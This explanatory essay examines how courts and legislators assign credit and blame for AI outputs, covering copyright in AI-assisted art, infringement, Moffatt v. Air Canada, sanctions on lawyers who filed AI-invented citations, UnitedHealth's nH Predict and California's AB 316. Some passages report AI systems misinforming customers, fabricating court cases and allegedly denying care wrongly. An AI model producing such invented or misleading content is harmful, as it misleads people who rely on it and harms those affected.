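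In the United States, people get copyright automatically when they write down or otherwise record an original work. But they generally have to register the work with the US Copyright Office before they can sue anyone for copying it, and on the application they state who the author is. Creators can lose rights if they claim too little authorship, or lose the registration if they claim too much.

### Thaler, who named a machine as the author

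Stephen Thaler, who named his DABUS system as an inventor, also tried to register the copyright in a picture called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". He listed another of his systems, the Creativity Machine, as the author and himself as the owner, and wrote that the picture was "Created autonomously by machine". The Copyright Office refused because no human had created the picture.

A federal appeals court upheld the refusal in March 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (Millett, 2025). The Copyright Act doesn't define "author", so the court looked at how the Act uses the word. Copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and some rights pass to the author's widow, widower or children. The Act also refers to authors' nationalities, signatures and intentions, and it treats machines as tools. An author doesn't need to have children, but the court concluded that these provisions together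 make sense only if authors are human, a rule called the *human authorship requirement*.

The court didn't decide whether the Constitution also requires a human author, or how much a person has to contribute when they use AI. Millett stressed that people can still copyright work they make with AI's help.

The court also didn't decide whether building and using the machine made Thaler the author, because he had raised that argument too late. He had repeatedly told the Copyright Office that the picture lacked "traditional human authorship", and didn't say until the district court that he had "provided instructions and directed his AI". The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, which leaves the ruling in place without endorsing it. *Supreme Court Denies Cert in AI Authorship Case* (Mayer Brown, 2026) reports that Thaler then told the firm he had neither prompted the system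 nor edited the picture. This could be consistent with his district court statement if the "instructions" were part of how he set the system up, but the two statements give quite different impressions of what he did.

### Allen, who named himself

Unlike Thaler, Jason Allen claimed authorship for himself. In 2022 he won the fine arts competition at the Colorado State Fair with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which he had generated with the AI system Midjourney. The win outraged artists around the world, according to 404 Media's *Creator of Infamous AI Painting Tells Court He's a Real Artist*. That September he applied to register the picture's copyright, named himself as its only author and didn't mention AI.

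Allen may not have meant to hide anything. The Copyright Office published its guidance on AI-generated material only in March 2023, and he argues that applicants don't have to list their tools. But the Office had already told applicants in its general rules to exclude material they hadn't created.

The Office learned about Midjourney from the press coverage. Its account of what happened next is in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). An examiner asked Allen for his prompts. He refused to hand them over, but said that they covered such things as the subject, genre, tone, colours, composition and era. He described the process as follows:

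1. He entered prompts at least 624 times, and each time Midjourney returned four images.
2. He chose an image and had Midjourney produce variations on it.
3. He accepted one of the results, retouched it in Photoshop and enlarged it with software that included another AI tool, Gigapixel AI.

The examiner thought Allen's own changes might qualify for copyright and offered to consider registering them if he excluded the Midjourney image from his claim. Allen declined, and the Office refused the application in December 2022. It confirmed its refusal twice in 2023.

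The offer probably wasn't worth much to Allen, because a copyright in the retouching alone would have given him little power to stop people from copying the scene itself. In *Plaintiff’s Complaint and Request for Declaratory Relief and Demand for Jury Trial*, Allen (2024) alleges that a man in Australia copied the entire picture into his own artwork and wrote that "as the IP never vested in Jason, no theft has occurred".

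### What do 624 prompts prove?

Both sides accept that Allen prompted Midjourney hundreds of times. Allen says this shows he kept working until the picture matched the one in his mind, while the Copyright Office says it shows he couldn't control what Midjourney drew and had to keep trying until he liked something.

Allen estimates that he spent about 114 hours reviewing images and revising his instructions. But in *Feist*, a 1991 case about telephone directories, the US Supreme Court held that a work needs at least a little creativity to be copyrighted and that hard work can't replace it. Allen replies that his 624 prompts show intention as well as effort.

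Allen relies most on a comparison with photography. In 1884 the Supreme Court upheld Napoleon Sarony's copyright in a portrait of Oscar Wilde, although a camera had formed the image. Allen says he used Midjourney in the same way, to give visible form to a picture he had imagined. In a 2025 motion, described in IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025), he adds that unforeseen results are a normal part of making art. Photographers also take hundreds of shots and keep one.

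The Office agrees that an author can use a machine. But Sarony posed Wilde and arranged the costume, draperies, light and shade, and those choices are visible in the photograph. The Office thinks Allen was more like a customer who commissions a painting, gives the artist general directions and rejects several attempts before accepting one. The artist creates the expression from the customer's ideas.

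The Office supports this with examples of how Midjourney worked at the time. The prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve green pitchers with different shapes, shades and eyes. Midjourney warned users that if they asked for a party with "no cake", they would probably get a cake. The Office also found no sign that Allen's first 623 prompts affected how the system handled the 624th.

These examples are good evidence that a short prompt leaves most of the picture undecided. They are weaker evidence about Allen's prompts, which may have been much more detailed. He could have addressed this by showing the prompts, but he told the Office that doing so would be like explaining a magic trick, which then "seems far less impressive". He also feared that an examiner would turn the request into a test of skill.

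Without the prompts, it is hard to tell which details Allen chose before he saw them. The Office points out that when he described his prompts to the examiner, he didn't claim to have specified the number of people, the particular dresses or the placement of the lights. But in his 2024 complaint, he says he envisioned women in Victorian dresses and space helmets, performing in a grand theatre with a large circular window. He may have asked for all of that in 2022, but anyone could write such a description after seeing the finished picture.

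Allen also describes Midjourney in two ways that don't fit together well. He says he is the author because it "simply executed" his detailed guidance. But to explain why he needed so many attempts, he says it sometimes ignored parts of his instructions, and he compares it to a cameraman who keeps failing to follow the director. If Midjourney ignored some instructions and filled the gaps with something else, at least part of the expression didn't come from him.

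That may be enough for the Office to win, because Allen wanted to register the whole picture. The court could decide that his prompts determined some of it and still uphold the refusal because he wouldn't exclude the rest. The ruling might then give little guidance on how much prompting makes someone an author.

Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) described Allen's case in the Colorado court as still pending on 28 May 2026. Allen had filed his latest reply in February, according to the Artificial Inventor Project.

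### When prompting might be enough

The U.S. Copyright Office set out its general position in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (January 2025). It concluded that with the technology then generally available, prompts alone don't give users enough control to make them authors. One of its examples was an AI-generated picture of a cat. According to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*, the picture included what the prompt had asked for, but the prompt hadn't specified the cat's breed, size, pose or expression, or the human hand that also appeared. The Office also rejected the argument that revising a prompt many times makes the user an author.

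The conclusion depends on the technology, and the Office promised to keep reviewing it. The Office notes that Allen could only accept or reject each whole image, and that his case doesn't concern newer systems that let users edit an image through successive instructions in plain English. Someone who tells such a system to move a lamp, turn the dress green and lower the singer's left arm, and gets exactly those changes, has a better claim to have arranged the scene, as Sarony did, although the system would still have drawn everything the person didn't mention.

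In *Li v. Liu* (2023), the Beijing Internet Court accepted that prompting can make someone an author. A man named Li had made a picture of a young woman with the AI system Stable Diffusion, and he sued a blogger who used it to illustrate a poem without his permission. Li set out the prompts and settings he had used, and the court held that his choices and adjustments reflected his own aesthetic judgment. It recognised him as the author and awarded him 500 yuan.

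The two countries' rules give creators different reasons to discuss their prompts. Li's prompts helped him win, while an American applicant who discloses theirs may only help the Office show what the prompts left out. Under British law, the creator's account can matter even less. The Artificial Inventor Project notes that when a computer-generated work has no human author, British law treats whoever made the necessary arrangements as its author. A person in Thaler's position might therefore be able to claim copyright there without falsely saying they drew the work.

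### How to disclaim the AI's part

An applicant to the US Copyright Office can claim the parts of a work they created themselves, even if they used AI for the rest. If the work contains more than a trivial amount of AI-generated material, they should exclude that material, which is called a *disclaimer*, and briefly describe what they created. The Office doesn't ask for percentages or a full list of tools. It treats other borrowed material in much the same way. Someone who writes an introduction to an out-of-copyright novel, for instance, can register the introduction but not the novel.

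The table shows how this would work in some common cases.

| What the creator did | What copyright can cover | What to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote a story and had AI check the grammar | The story | Normally nothing |
| Wrote prompts and chose one of the resulting images | Nothing in the image, in the Office's view | The image |
| Wrote a comic's text and arranged AI images around it | The text and the arrangement | The individual images |
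| Edited an AI image by hand | The edits, if they are creative enough | The rest of the image |
| Gave the AI their own drawing to develop | The parts of the drawing still visible in the result | Whatever the AI added |

Kristina Kashtanova registered the comic *Zarya of the Dawn* without disclosing that Midjourney had generated its images. When the US Copyright Office found out, it replaced the registration with a narrower one that covered the text and the way Kashtanova had selected and arranged the images, but not the individual images as Midjourney had produced them.

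The Office had registered hundreds of works containing AI-generated material by January 2025, and a year later it put the number in the thousands. Nobody knows how many other applicants used AI without disclosing it. The Office examines about half a million applications a year and relies largely on what applicants tell it. It questioned Allen because his prize had made the news. An unknown illustrator who submitted a similar picture without mentioning AI would probably have received a certificate.

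That certificate might not survive a lawsuit. Under section 411(b) of the Copyright Act, a registration that contains wrong information remains valid unless the applicant knew the information was wrong and the Copyright Office would have refused the registration if it had known the truth. When someone makes this accusation in court, the judge has to ask the Office whether it would have refused.

The Supreme Court explained what "knew" means in *Unicolors v. H&M* (2022). Unicolors, a fabric company, had registered 31 designs in a single application, although it hadn't first published them all together as the rules required. When Unicolors accused H&M of copying one of the designs, H&M argued that the registration was invalid. The Court held that a registration can survive an honest mistake about the law, just as it can survive an honest mistake about the facts. But judges don't have to believe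 a claim of ignorance. They can consider how obvious the mistake was and how experienced the applicant was, and they can treat someone who deliberately avoided learning the truth as having known it.

This rule treats honest mistakes differently from deliberate ones. An author who forgot that a chatbot had written a paragraph, as many of Zindulka and colleagues' participants might have, would probably keep the registration. So might an artist who in 2022 believed that Midjourney was legally no different from a camera. An artist who had received a letter like Allen's and then applied again without mentioning AI would find it much harder to plead ignorance.

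The penalty is also quite mild. The Office cites *Oliver v. Meow Wolf* (2023), in which a court invalidated the registration of a claimant who had knowingly failed to exclude someone else's material. Lying about an important fact in an application can also bring a fine of up to $2,500. But copyright doesn't depend on registration, so a creator who loses the registration still owns the copyright in whatever they created themselves.

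### If the image copies someone else's work

Suppose an illustrator asks an AI system for "a brave mouse detective" and sells the result on T-shirts, not realising that the mouse is almost identical to a character in another artist's comic. The Office would say that the illustrator isn't the author of the mouse. But if the image copies protected parts of the comic, the illustrator can still be liable for infringement.

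These answers are consistent because authorship and infringement have different legal tests. A person must create expression to be an author, but can infringe a copyright just by copying, displaying or selling someone else's expression without permission or a defence. For example, a novelist can sue someone who photocopies the novel and sells the copies, even though that person has created nothing.

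Someone can also infringe without meaning to. In 1976 an American court found that George Harrison had subconsciously copied "He's So Fine" in his song "My Sweet Lord", and held that this was still infringement. Intent mainly affects how much the infringer owes. The comic's artist can often choose damages set by statute, usually between $750 and $30,000 for each work. A judge can reduce them to $200 if the infringer had no reason to know about the copying, or raise them to $150,000 if it was deliberate.

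A user can be liable for an image and get no rights in it, which resembles the credit–blame asymmetry that Porsdam Mann and colleagues describe. But they assume that the user was careless, whereas the illustrator could be liable even after checking carefully.

Prompting alone is a harder case, because American courts generally ask whose own action produced the copy. If the illustrator had asked for the comic's mouse by name, their role would be clear. With an innocent prompt, the system's developer may have had more to do with the resemblance, because it chose the training data and built the model. The illustrator may also have a defence, because a person who independently draws a similar mouse doesn't infringe. It is unclear how well this defence would work for someone who had never seen the comic but used a model trained on it. Whatever the prompt, printing and selling the T-shirts are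 the illustrator's own acts.

Copyright owners are suing both kinds of operator. Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* reports that in late 2025 a New York judge ruled that claims against OpenAI over its systems' outputs could proceed. Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use* reports that Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are suing Midjourney.

The film company Alcon, which helped to produce *Blade Runner 2049*, accuses Tesla of using AI to imitate the film in a promotional image. Loeb & Loeb's *Alcon Entertainment LLC v. Tesla Inc* (2026) reports that the court declined to decide at an early stage whether the *fair use* defence, which permits some unlicensed copying, protects Tesla. A freelance artist also accused the publisher Hachette of using AI to make book covers based on his art. Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now* reports that a judge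 dismissed the claims because the artist hadn't shown that the covers were similar enough. So someone who uses AI doesn't infringe copyright if the output copies nothing protected.

### Telling both stories about the same mouse

The illustrator may be tempted to give two accounts. To register the picture, they could say, "I decided how the mouse looked, and the AI carried out my instructions." When the comic's artist complains, they could say, "The AI came up with the mouse. I only asked for a detective."

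The second account won't clear the illustrator, but it could reduce the damages if a judge believes it. The first account makes the second harder to believe, because someone who decided every detail of a nearly identical mouse seems to have copied it on purpose. The comic's artist could quote the registration application to make that point. The second account would also make it harder for the illustrator to stop other people from copying the mouse.

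If the illustrator had painted the street behind the mouse by hand, they could honestly register the street and exclude the mouse. They would give up nothing that the Office thinks they own. If the comic's artist later sued, the illustrator would also have a statement, made before the dispute, that the mouse was the AI's work.

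## What happens when an operator tells a court that the AI did it?

The illustrator who says "The AI came up with the mouse" would be making the kind of excuse other operators have already tried in court. It rarely works, because judges want to know what the operator did, and blaming the AI doesn't explain that. At least one large company has argued the opposite in its defense, saying that humans made the decisions and the AI only advised them.

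### An airline and its chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offers reduced bereavement fares, and the website's chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could claim one within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The chatbot's answer linked to another page on the site, which said that the airline doesn't grant these fares after travel.

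Moffatt paid about 1,630 Canadian dollars for two flights and applied for a partial refund within a week. Air Canada refused. One of its representatives admitted by email that the chatbot had used "misleading words", and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. But when Moffatt brought a small claim, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told customers.

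In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024), on behalf of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, rejected the argument that the AI, not its operator, was responsible. He treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving people wrong information that they reasonably rely on and are harmed by. He wrote that a chatbot is "still just a part of Air Canada's website", so the airline is as responsible for its answers as for any other page. Air Canada said Moffatt could have found the right information elsewhere on the site. Rivers replied that customers shouldn't have to check one part of a website against another, and that the airline hadn't explained why they should trust the page more than the chatbot. He ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, which was $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

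Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, wrote that Air Canada's argument amounted to calling its chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The phrase is now widely attributed to the airline itself. By his account, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from any of its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, and never explained why. That argument would also excuse the airline when a human employee misinforms a customer, so it doesn't depend on the chatbot being autonomous.

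The decision is well known, but it came from a small claims tribunal whose rulings don't bind other courts. Rivers also had little evidence from Air Canada, which didn't say what kind of chatbot it used and relied on contract terms without providing a copy of them. Moffatt used the chatbot almost three weeks before the release of ChatGPT, so it may have been much simpler than the systems companies use now. But Rivers's reasoning would apply to a more advanced chatbot too, because he looked at who ran the website and whether that company had taken reasonable care.

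### Lawyers who filed invented cases

AI systems sometimes invent court cases, or cite real ones for points those cases don't support. Lawyers who file such material are in much the same position as the consultant with the false figure, since they asked for the text and could have checked it. But the lawyers have to explain themselves to a judge, often in public.

The first famous example was *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023. Two New York lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up, and gave evasive answers when the court asked about them. Judge Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 fine and wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had come clean sooner.

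Courts now frequently deal with AI-fabricated material, and the researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of their decisions about it. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that the database listed 712 decisions worldwide in December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that the total had passed 2,000 by 17 November 2026. Most of these cases involve people who represent themselves, but in August the database included 497 American cases in which lawyers had relied on material that AI made up.

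The database only covers errors that someone caught and a court wrote about. A lawyer who wins with a good AI-written argument rarely has to tell anyone that AI wrote it. So in these decisions many lawyers disclaim bad outputs, but the decisions can't show whether the same lawyers take credit for good ones.

In September 2026 the New Mexico Supreme Court fined a defence lawyer $5,000 and held him in contempt over a brief he filed in a client's appeal of a murder conviction. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that the brief contained testimony from witnesses who didn't exist. The lawyer had given ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials, and expected "a bulletproof summary". He said he hadn't understood how much AI could make up, and one of the justices asked him whether he ever watched the news.

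The court said the lawyer had shown a lack of remorse and a lack of concern for his client, who is serving a life sentence. The lawyer told Reuters that he was remorseful and had made "an honest mistake". Both could be partly right, because someone can make an honest mistake and still respond to it badly.

A Florida lawyer gave a stranger account of his involvement. Rothstein-Youakim (2026), in *Capital Standard, LLC v. U.S. Bank National Association*, counts at least 31 places in the lawyer's brief where he cited or quoted real cases for things that aren't in them. The opposing bank pointed out two of them. The lawyer's next brief added 15 more errors, including a citation to a case that doesn't exist. In January 2026 the court ordered him to produce every case he had cited and highlight the passage he was relying on. He didn't respond for more than a month.

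When he did respond, he wrote that he had used AI as a "supplemental research tool" and hadn't fully appreciated that it could produce false citations. Because most of his legal argument rested on false authority, the judges concluded that AI had been his main research tool or his only one. They also said that, three years after *Mata*, no practising lawyer could still plead ignorance of the risk.

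He was trying to blame the AI while playing down how much he had used it. Minimizing the AI's role made him look more like a lawyer who had done his own research, but it also made the 46 errors harder to explain. The court fined him $1,500, including $500 for answering late. It also referred him to the Florida Bar and ordered him to personally pay the bank's legal fees for answering his brief.

### What a signature settles

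A copyright registration can survive an honest mistake, but the same excuse doesn't save a lawyer who files an invented case, because the lawyer signed the document. Under Rule 11 of the US federal courts, a lawyer who signs and files a document certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe its legal arguments have support in existing law. A lawyer who cites cases without reading them hasn't made that inquiry.

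In *Lifetime Well LLC v. IBSpot.com Inc* (Kearney, 2026), a federal court in Pennsylvania rejected a New York lawyer's attempt to excuse herself by pointing to her law clerk. The newly hired clerk had helped prepare a motion and used AI research tools without telling the firm. The lawyer argued that she had acted reasonably because she had asked the clerk to double-check the citations and the clerk had assured her that this was done. The court answered that lawyers can't delegate the duty to check citations, which applies to whoever signs, however the firm divides the work. A lawyer can also breach this duty through carelessness, without intending to deceive.

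A judge therefore doesn't have to work out whether a false citation came from the chatbot, the clerk or the lawyer before deciding who is responsible for it. If several lawyers signed the filing, they are all responsible. In a Kansas patent case, the judge held responsible the lawyer who had used ChatGPT, the lawyer's partners and local counsel, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *judge issues public admonition 12000 sanctions for hallucinations* (2026).

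In June 2026, Florida made it explicit in its rules that anyone who signs a court filing represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". Rothstein-Youakim thinks this only spelled out what a signature already meant.

Lawyers who sign a filing are also held to the same standard whether they win or lose. In the Pennsylvania case, the motion with the false citations had partly succeeded, and the local lawyer who co-signed it cited this as a reason for leniency. Kearney refused, because courts can't forbid false citations only when the argument loses. If the partner at the consulting firm took the same view, the ten-minute skim would be just as unacceptable for the report that won the contract.

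But preventing further errors takes more than knowing who must answer for them. The New York lawyer responded by firing the clerk. She didn't correct the motion, even though the other side had flagged a false quotation and her firm had caught the clerk using AI in two other cases that same day. When the court demanded an explanation, she ran the clerk's notes on the cases through AI detectors, and nothing in her response showed that she had read the cases herself. Kearney called the firing "a misallocation of responsibility". He thought the firm's main problem was how it supervised and trained new lawyers, and that problem would remain after the clerk left.

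### Does owning up reduce the penalty?

Several recent cases suggest that lawyers do better when they accept responsibility. Kearney fined the New York lawyer $4,000 but didn't fine the local lawyer, who had signed the motion without reading the cases in it. The local lawyer had admitted this, apologised, taken a course on AI and arranged to receive future filings at least 48 hours in advance. Kearney only required him to send the ruling to a local lawyers' association as a lesson for its members.

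A Delaware case from November 2026 ended in a similar way. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a magistrate judge found three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct. Two received $3,000 sanctions. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors anyway, and the judge spared him.

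In the Kansas case, by contrast, the lawyer who took responsibility received the heaviest penalty, according to Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* (2026).

The table compares these responses with those in New Mexico and Florida, and in a California appeal that the law professor Eugene Volokh described on his blog at Reason.

| Lawyer | How the lawyer responded | Result |
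|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania, lead counsel | Blamed a law clerk and a short deadline | $4,000 |
| Pennsylvania, local counsel | Accepted responsibility and changed how he works | No fine |
| Delaware, local counsel | Accepted responsibility despite receiving the brief late | No fine |
| Kansas, lead lawyer | Took responsibility | $5,000, and loss of permission to appear in that court |
| California | Admitted using AI, but blamed a "communication error" with a paralegal | $1,500 |
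| Florida | Ignored the court, then accepted "full responsibility" without apologising | $1,500, the other side's fees and referral to the Bar |
| New Mexico | Said it was an honest mistake | $5,000, contempt and referral to a disciplinary board |

The two lawyers who escaped a fine were both local counsel who had signed a brief someone else wrote. They may have been treated leniently because they did less, and it is also easier to be gracious about an error that started with a colleague. The Kansas lawyer probably got the largest fine because he was the most at fault, and taking responsibility couldn't change that. Courts also vary widely in how much they fine people, so comparing a $1,500 fine in Florida with a $5,000 fine in New Mexico can't show how much remorse reduces a fine.

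Judges sometimes give a lawyer credit for honesty. Rothstein-Youakim cites a New York judge who set a fine at $1,000 partly because of the lawyer's "candor and sincere regret". A California court called its $10,000 fine "conservative" because the lawyer had expressed remorse and said the errors were unintentional. But the Florida court had earlier sanctioned a lawyer who was "deeply remorseful". So owning up probably reduces some penalties without preventing sanctions. Researchers could test this by comparing lawyers who made similar errors before the same judges, perhaps starting with Charlotin's database.

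The evidence is clearer that lawyers make things worse when they repeat errors after someone has pointed them out. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York appeal in which a lawyer cited many of the fake cases after learning of the problem and was sanctioned $5,000 for those citations. In another New York case, a lawyer obscured and repeated the errors, and the judge punished this with a default judgment, so the lawyer's side lost without a trial.

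If judges reward remorse, lawyers have a reason to express it even when they don't feel it. Correcting the document early is more convincing because the lawyer has to give something up to do it. The California lawyer withdrew his false quotations only a few days before the hearing, more than three months after he realised that nobody had verified them. The court accepted that he hadn't meant to mislead anyone but still held the delay against him. It also noted that his excuse didn't help much, because no lawyer would have read the cases even if the paralegal had understood him correctly.

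### An insurer that says humans decided

The insurer UnitedHealth, accused of letting its nH Predict algorithm deny care after hospital stays, offers the opposite defence, that human reviewers made the decisions. According to Killoran and Park's account of the lawsuit, the patients' families also allege that UnitedHealth knew the tool had a 90% error rate and kept using it because fewer than 1% of patients appeal. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing.

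The 90% figure is based on how often UnitedHealth's denials were reversed when patients appealed. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among all denials could be much lower. But if hardly anyone appeals, most wrongful denials would never be discovered, so a low number of reversals wouldn't show that the tool works well either.

UnitedHealth is still responsible for the denials, because the reviewers were acting on its behalf. But its argument makes the denials easier to defend, since a clinician's decision about one patient sounds much more reasonable than a prediction that a company applied to thousands of people.

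The argument is also central to what remains of the lawsuit. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the families' claims, but let them argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts with patients, which said that clinical staff and physicians would make the coverage decisions. UnitedHealth has a good answer to that claim if human reviewers made the decisions, but if they almost always did what the algorithm recommended, the families can argue that the company didn't keep its promise. The case was still going on when Killoran and Park wrote about it in April 2026.

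The court will need evidence of what the reviewers did, such as how often they departed from the algorithm's prediction and whether UnitedHealth discouraged this. A statement that humans made the final decision doesn't show how they made it, just as the consultant's "I checked the result" doesn't show that the check was a ten-minute skim.

### California bans the autonomous-AI defence

An *autonomous-AI defence* is a defendant's argument that they aren't liable because the AI caused the harm on its own. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), known as AB 316, added a ban on this defence to the state's Civil Code as section 1714.46. Since 1 January 2026, defendants in lawsuits over harm that an AI allegedly caused can't defend themselves by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

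The ban applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI. The law firm Baker Botts reads this as covering the whole supply chain, from the company that built the model to the businesses that adapt it, put it into a product or deploy it. A business can't use the defence even if it knew little about how its supplier's model works. The wording also seems to cover individual users like the consultant.

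California banned this defence before anyone was known to have won a case with it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, says there were no examples of defendants using it successfully. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, also titled *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), calls it a "theoretical defense" that nobody appeared to have used in California and that probably wouldn't have worked.

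Both committees gave Air Canada as their example of someone trying this defence. The Senate committee quoted a news article that attributed Rivers's phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline. So the main example of the defence that California banned was a tribunal member's summary of an airline's argument in another country, and the airline may not have been talking about autonomy at all.

Supporters still wanted to act early. The Children's Advocacy Institute, which co-sponsored the bill, told the Assembly committee that courts had taken 25 years to decide that Amazon's marketplace was subject to the same product liability laws as a corner shop. It didn't want injured people to wait that long for an answer about AI. Its *Request for Signature* (2025), a letter to the governor, added that an AI has no bank account or liability insurance, so someone who could only blame the AI would get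 nothing. The institute also expected the ban to save both sides money by removing an argument that companies could spend years litigating.

The letter compares AI to a dangerous dog, whose negligent owner can't shift the blame to the dog. The comparison explains the basic idea well, but AB 316 is weaker than California's dog-bite law, which generally makes owners pay for a bite even if they were careful. Under AB 316, the injured person still has to prove whatever the ordinary law requires, which often includes carelessness.

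Opponents worried that the bill would have much the same effect as the dog-bite rule. The trade group TechNet told the Assembly committee that the bill would remove arguments about foreseeability, careful design and user error, and could make companies liable for any harm associated with AI. Another group, Chamber of Progress, said the bill "puts the cart before the horse" by deciding what defendants can't argue before anyone has settled when people should be able to sue. The committee replied that the bill didn't change the grounds for liability, and that opponents hadn't explained why a defendant should be able to escape liability by blaming the tool.

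The early version of the bill contained only the ban, so TechNet's worry was understandable. By the time the Senate committee considered the bill, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had narrowed their objection. They said they understood the aim but feared that judges might exclude any evidence about the AI, even if relevant to causation, foreseeability or other people's fault. Legislators then added a subsection that protects those three kinds of evidence. According to the Children's Advocacy Institute, the Senate's amendments removed the opposition, and the legislature passed the bill unanimously.

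### What defendants can still argue

The table shows how AB 316 would probably affect some of the arguments the consultant could make if the client sued in California over the false figure.

| Argument | Can the consultant make it? |
|---|---|
| "The AI made up the figure by itself, so I'm not liable." | No |
| "The client would have lost the money anyway." | Yes, because it is about causation |
| "Nobody could have expected the system to do this." | Yes, because it is about foreseeability |
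| "The developer knew about this fault and didn't warn us." | Yes, because it is about someone else's fault |
| "I checked the figures as carefully as any good consultant would." | Yes, because AB 316 doesn't affect it |

The first and third arguments overlap. A defendant who can't argue that the AI acted on its own may still be able to use the same facts to argue that nobody could have foreseen what it did. According to an earlier analysis quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill was meant to stop defendants from arguing that an AI had acted unforeseeably. But the final law expressly allows evidence about foreseeability.

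Judges will have to decide how defendants can use an AI's actions in their defense. One sensible reading is that defendants can describe what the AI did to show that they took reasonable care, but can't ask a jury to treat the AI as the responsible party. The law lets defendants point to the fault of any other "person or entity", and an AI system probably isn't either.

This could make a difference with juries. If jurors, like Carro and Lagnado's participants, blame users less when the AI chose the harmful step itself, a defendant may get much of the benefit of the banned argument by making the permitted one. The argument would be weak for the consultant either way, because invented figures are a well-known risk. It would be much stronger for someone whose AI agent did something new and surprising after a day of unsupervised work. The Assembly committee expected this kind of case to become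 more common and strain the ordinary rules.

AB 316 also doesn't cover UnitedHealth's kind of defence. It stops defendants from exaggerating how independent the AI was, but a company can still tell a California court that its employees made the decision and the AI only advised them, even if this exaggerates how much the employees did.

As of early December 2026, no published court decision seemed to have applied the ban, which is less than a year old, and lawsuits take time. The ban's effect may also be hard to see, because it works whenever a defendant's lawyer decides not to use the argument. Baker Botts expects the remaining defences to become more important, and advises companies to keep records of how they test and monitor their AI systems and supervise high-stakes decisions.

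Utah's rule, passed in 2024, is narrower than AB 316. It stops companies accused of breaking certain consumer protection laws from defending themselves by saying that generative AI made the statement or committed the act. Texas's AI law took effect on the same day as AB 316, but Baker Botts describes it as focusing on intentional misconduct instead of on the harm an AI causes, so an operator who was merely careless would have less to fear from it.

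### Europe's rules for defective products

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

| | AB 316 | The EU directive |
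|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Anyone who developed, modified or used the AI | Mainly manufacturers, but also importers and anyone who substantially modifies a product |
| What the injured person must prove | Whatever the law already required | A defect, harm and a link between them |
| Which harms it covers | Any harm someone can sue over | Death, injury, and damage to private property or data |
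| What happens if the defendant says "the AI acted on its own" | The court won't accept it as a defence | It may help to show that the product was defective |

The last row shows the biggest difference for a developer. When European courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider its ability to keep learning after it goes on sale. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm.

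This answers part of Matthias's argument that a manufacturer can't fairly be responsible for what a lift learns after the sale. Under the directive, if the lift learned to close its doors on people, the manufacturer could have to pay for their injuries even if nobody proved the manufacturer had been careless. That doesn't show that the manufacturer deserves moral blame, but the injured people could be compensated without settling that question.

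The directive also makes it harder for companies to benefit from withholding evidence. If an injured person has a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect if one is likely and the technology is so complicated that proving it would be excessively difficult for the person.

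Manufacturers still have some defences. In most circumstances, they can avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, although EU countries can limit this defence. This is harder to prove than "nobody could have foreseen this" because it depends on what experts anywhere could have found out, not on what the company expected.

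The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help Moffatt, the consultant's client, or the executive who missed a meeting because of Matthias's lift. The client would have to rely on its contract with the firm or on ordinary negligence law, and a judge would probably ask more about the ten-minute skim than about the AI.

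## How do AI companies describe their systems' successes and failures?

Unlike the consultant, a company that sells an AI system gains when the system gets the credit for successes and a person gets the blame for failures, because customers pay for what the system can do. Saying "our AI found a new enzyme" advertises the product better than saying "our biologists found a new enzyme", and saying "the engineer set it up wrongly" hurts sales less than saying "the tool deleted the system".

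In public announcements and apologies, AI companies will probably lean towards praising the machine and blaming people, but other interests can outweigh their interest in doing so. A company that wants a patent needs a human inventor, and an insurer accused of letting an algorithm decide, like UnitedHealth, prefers to say that humans made the decisions.

### An enzyme system found by Claude

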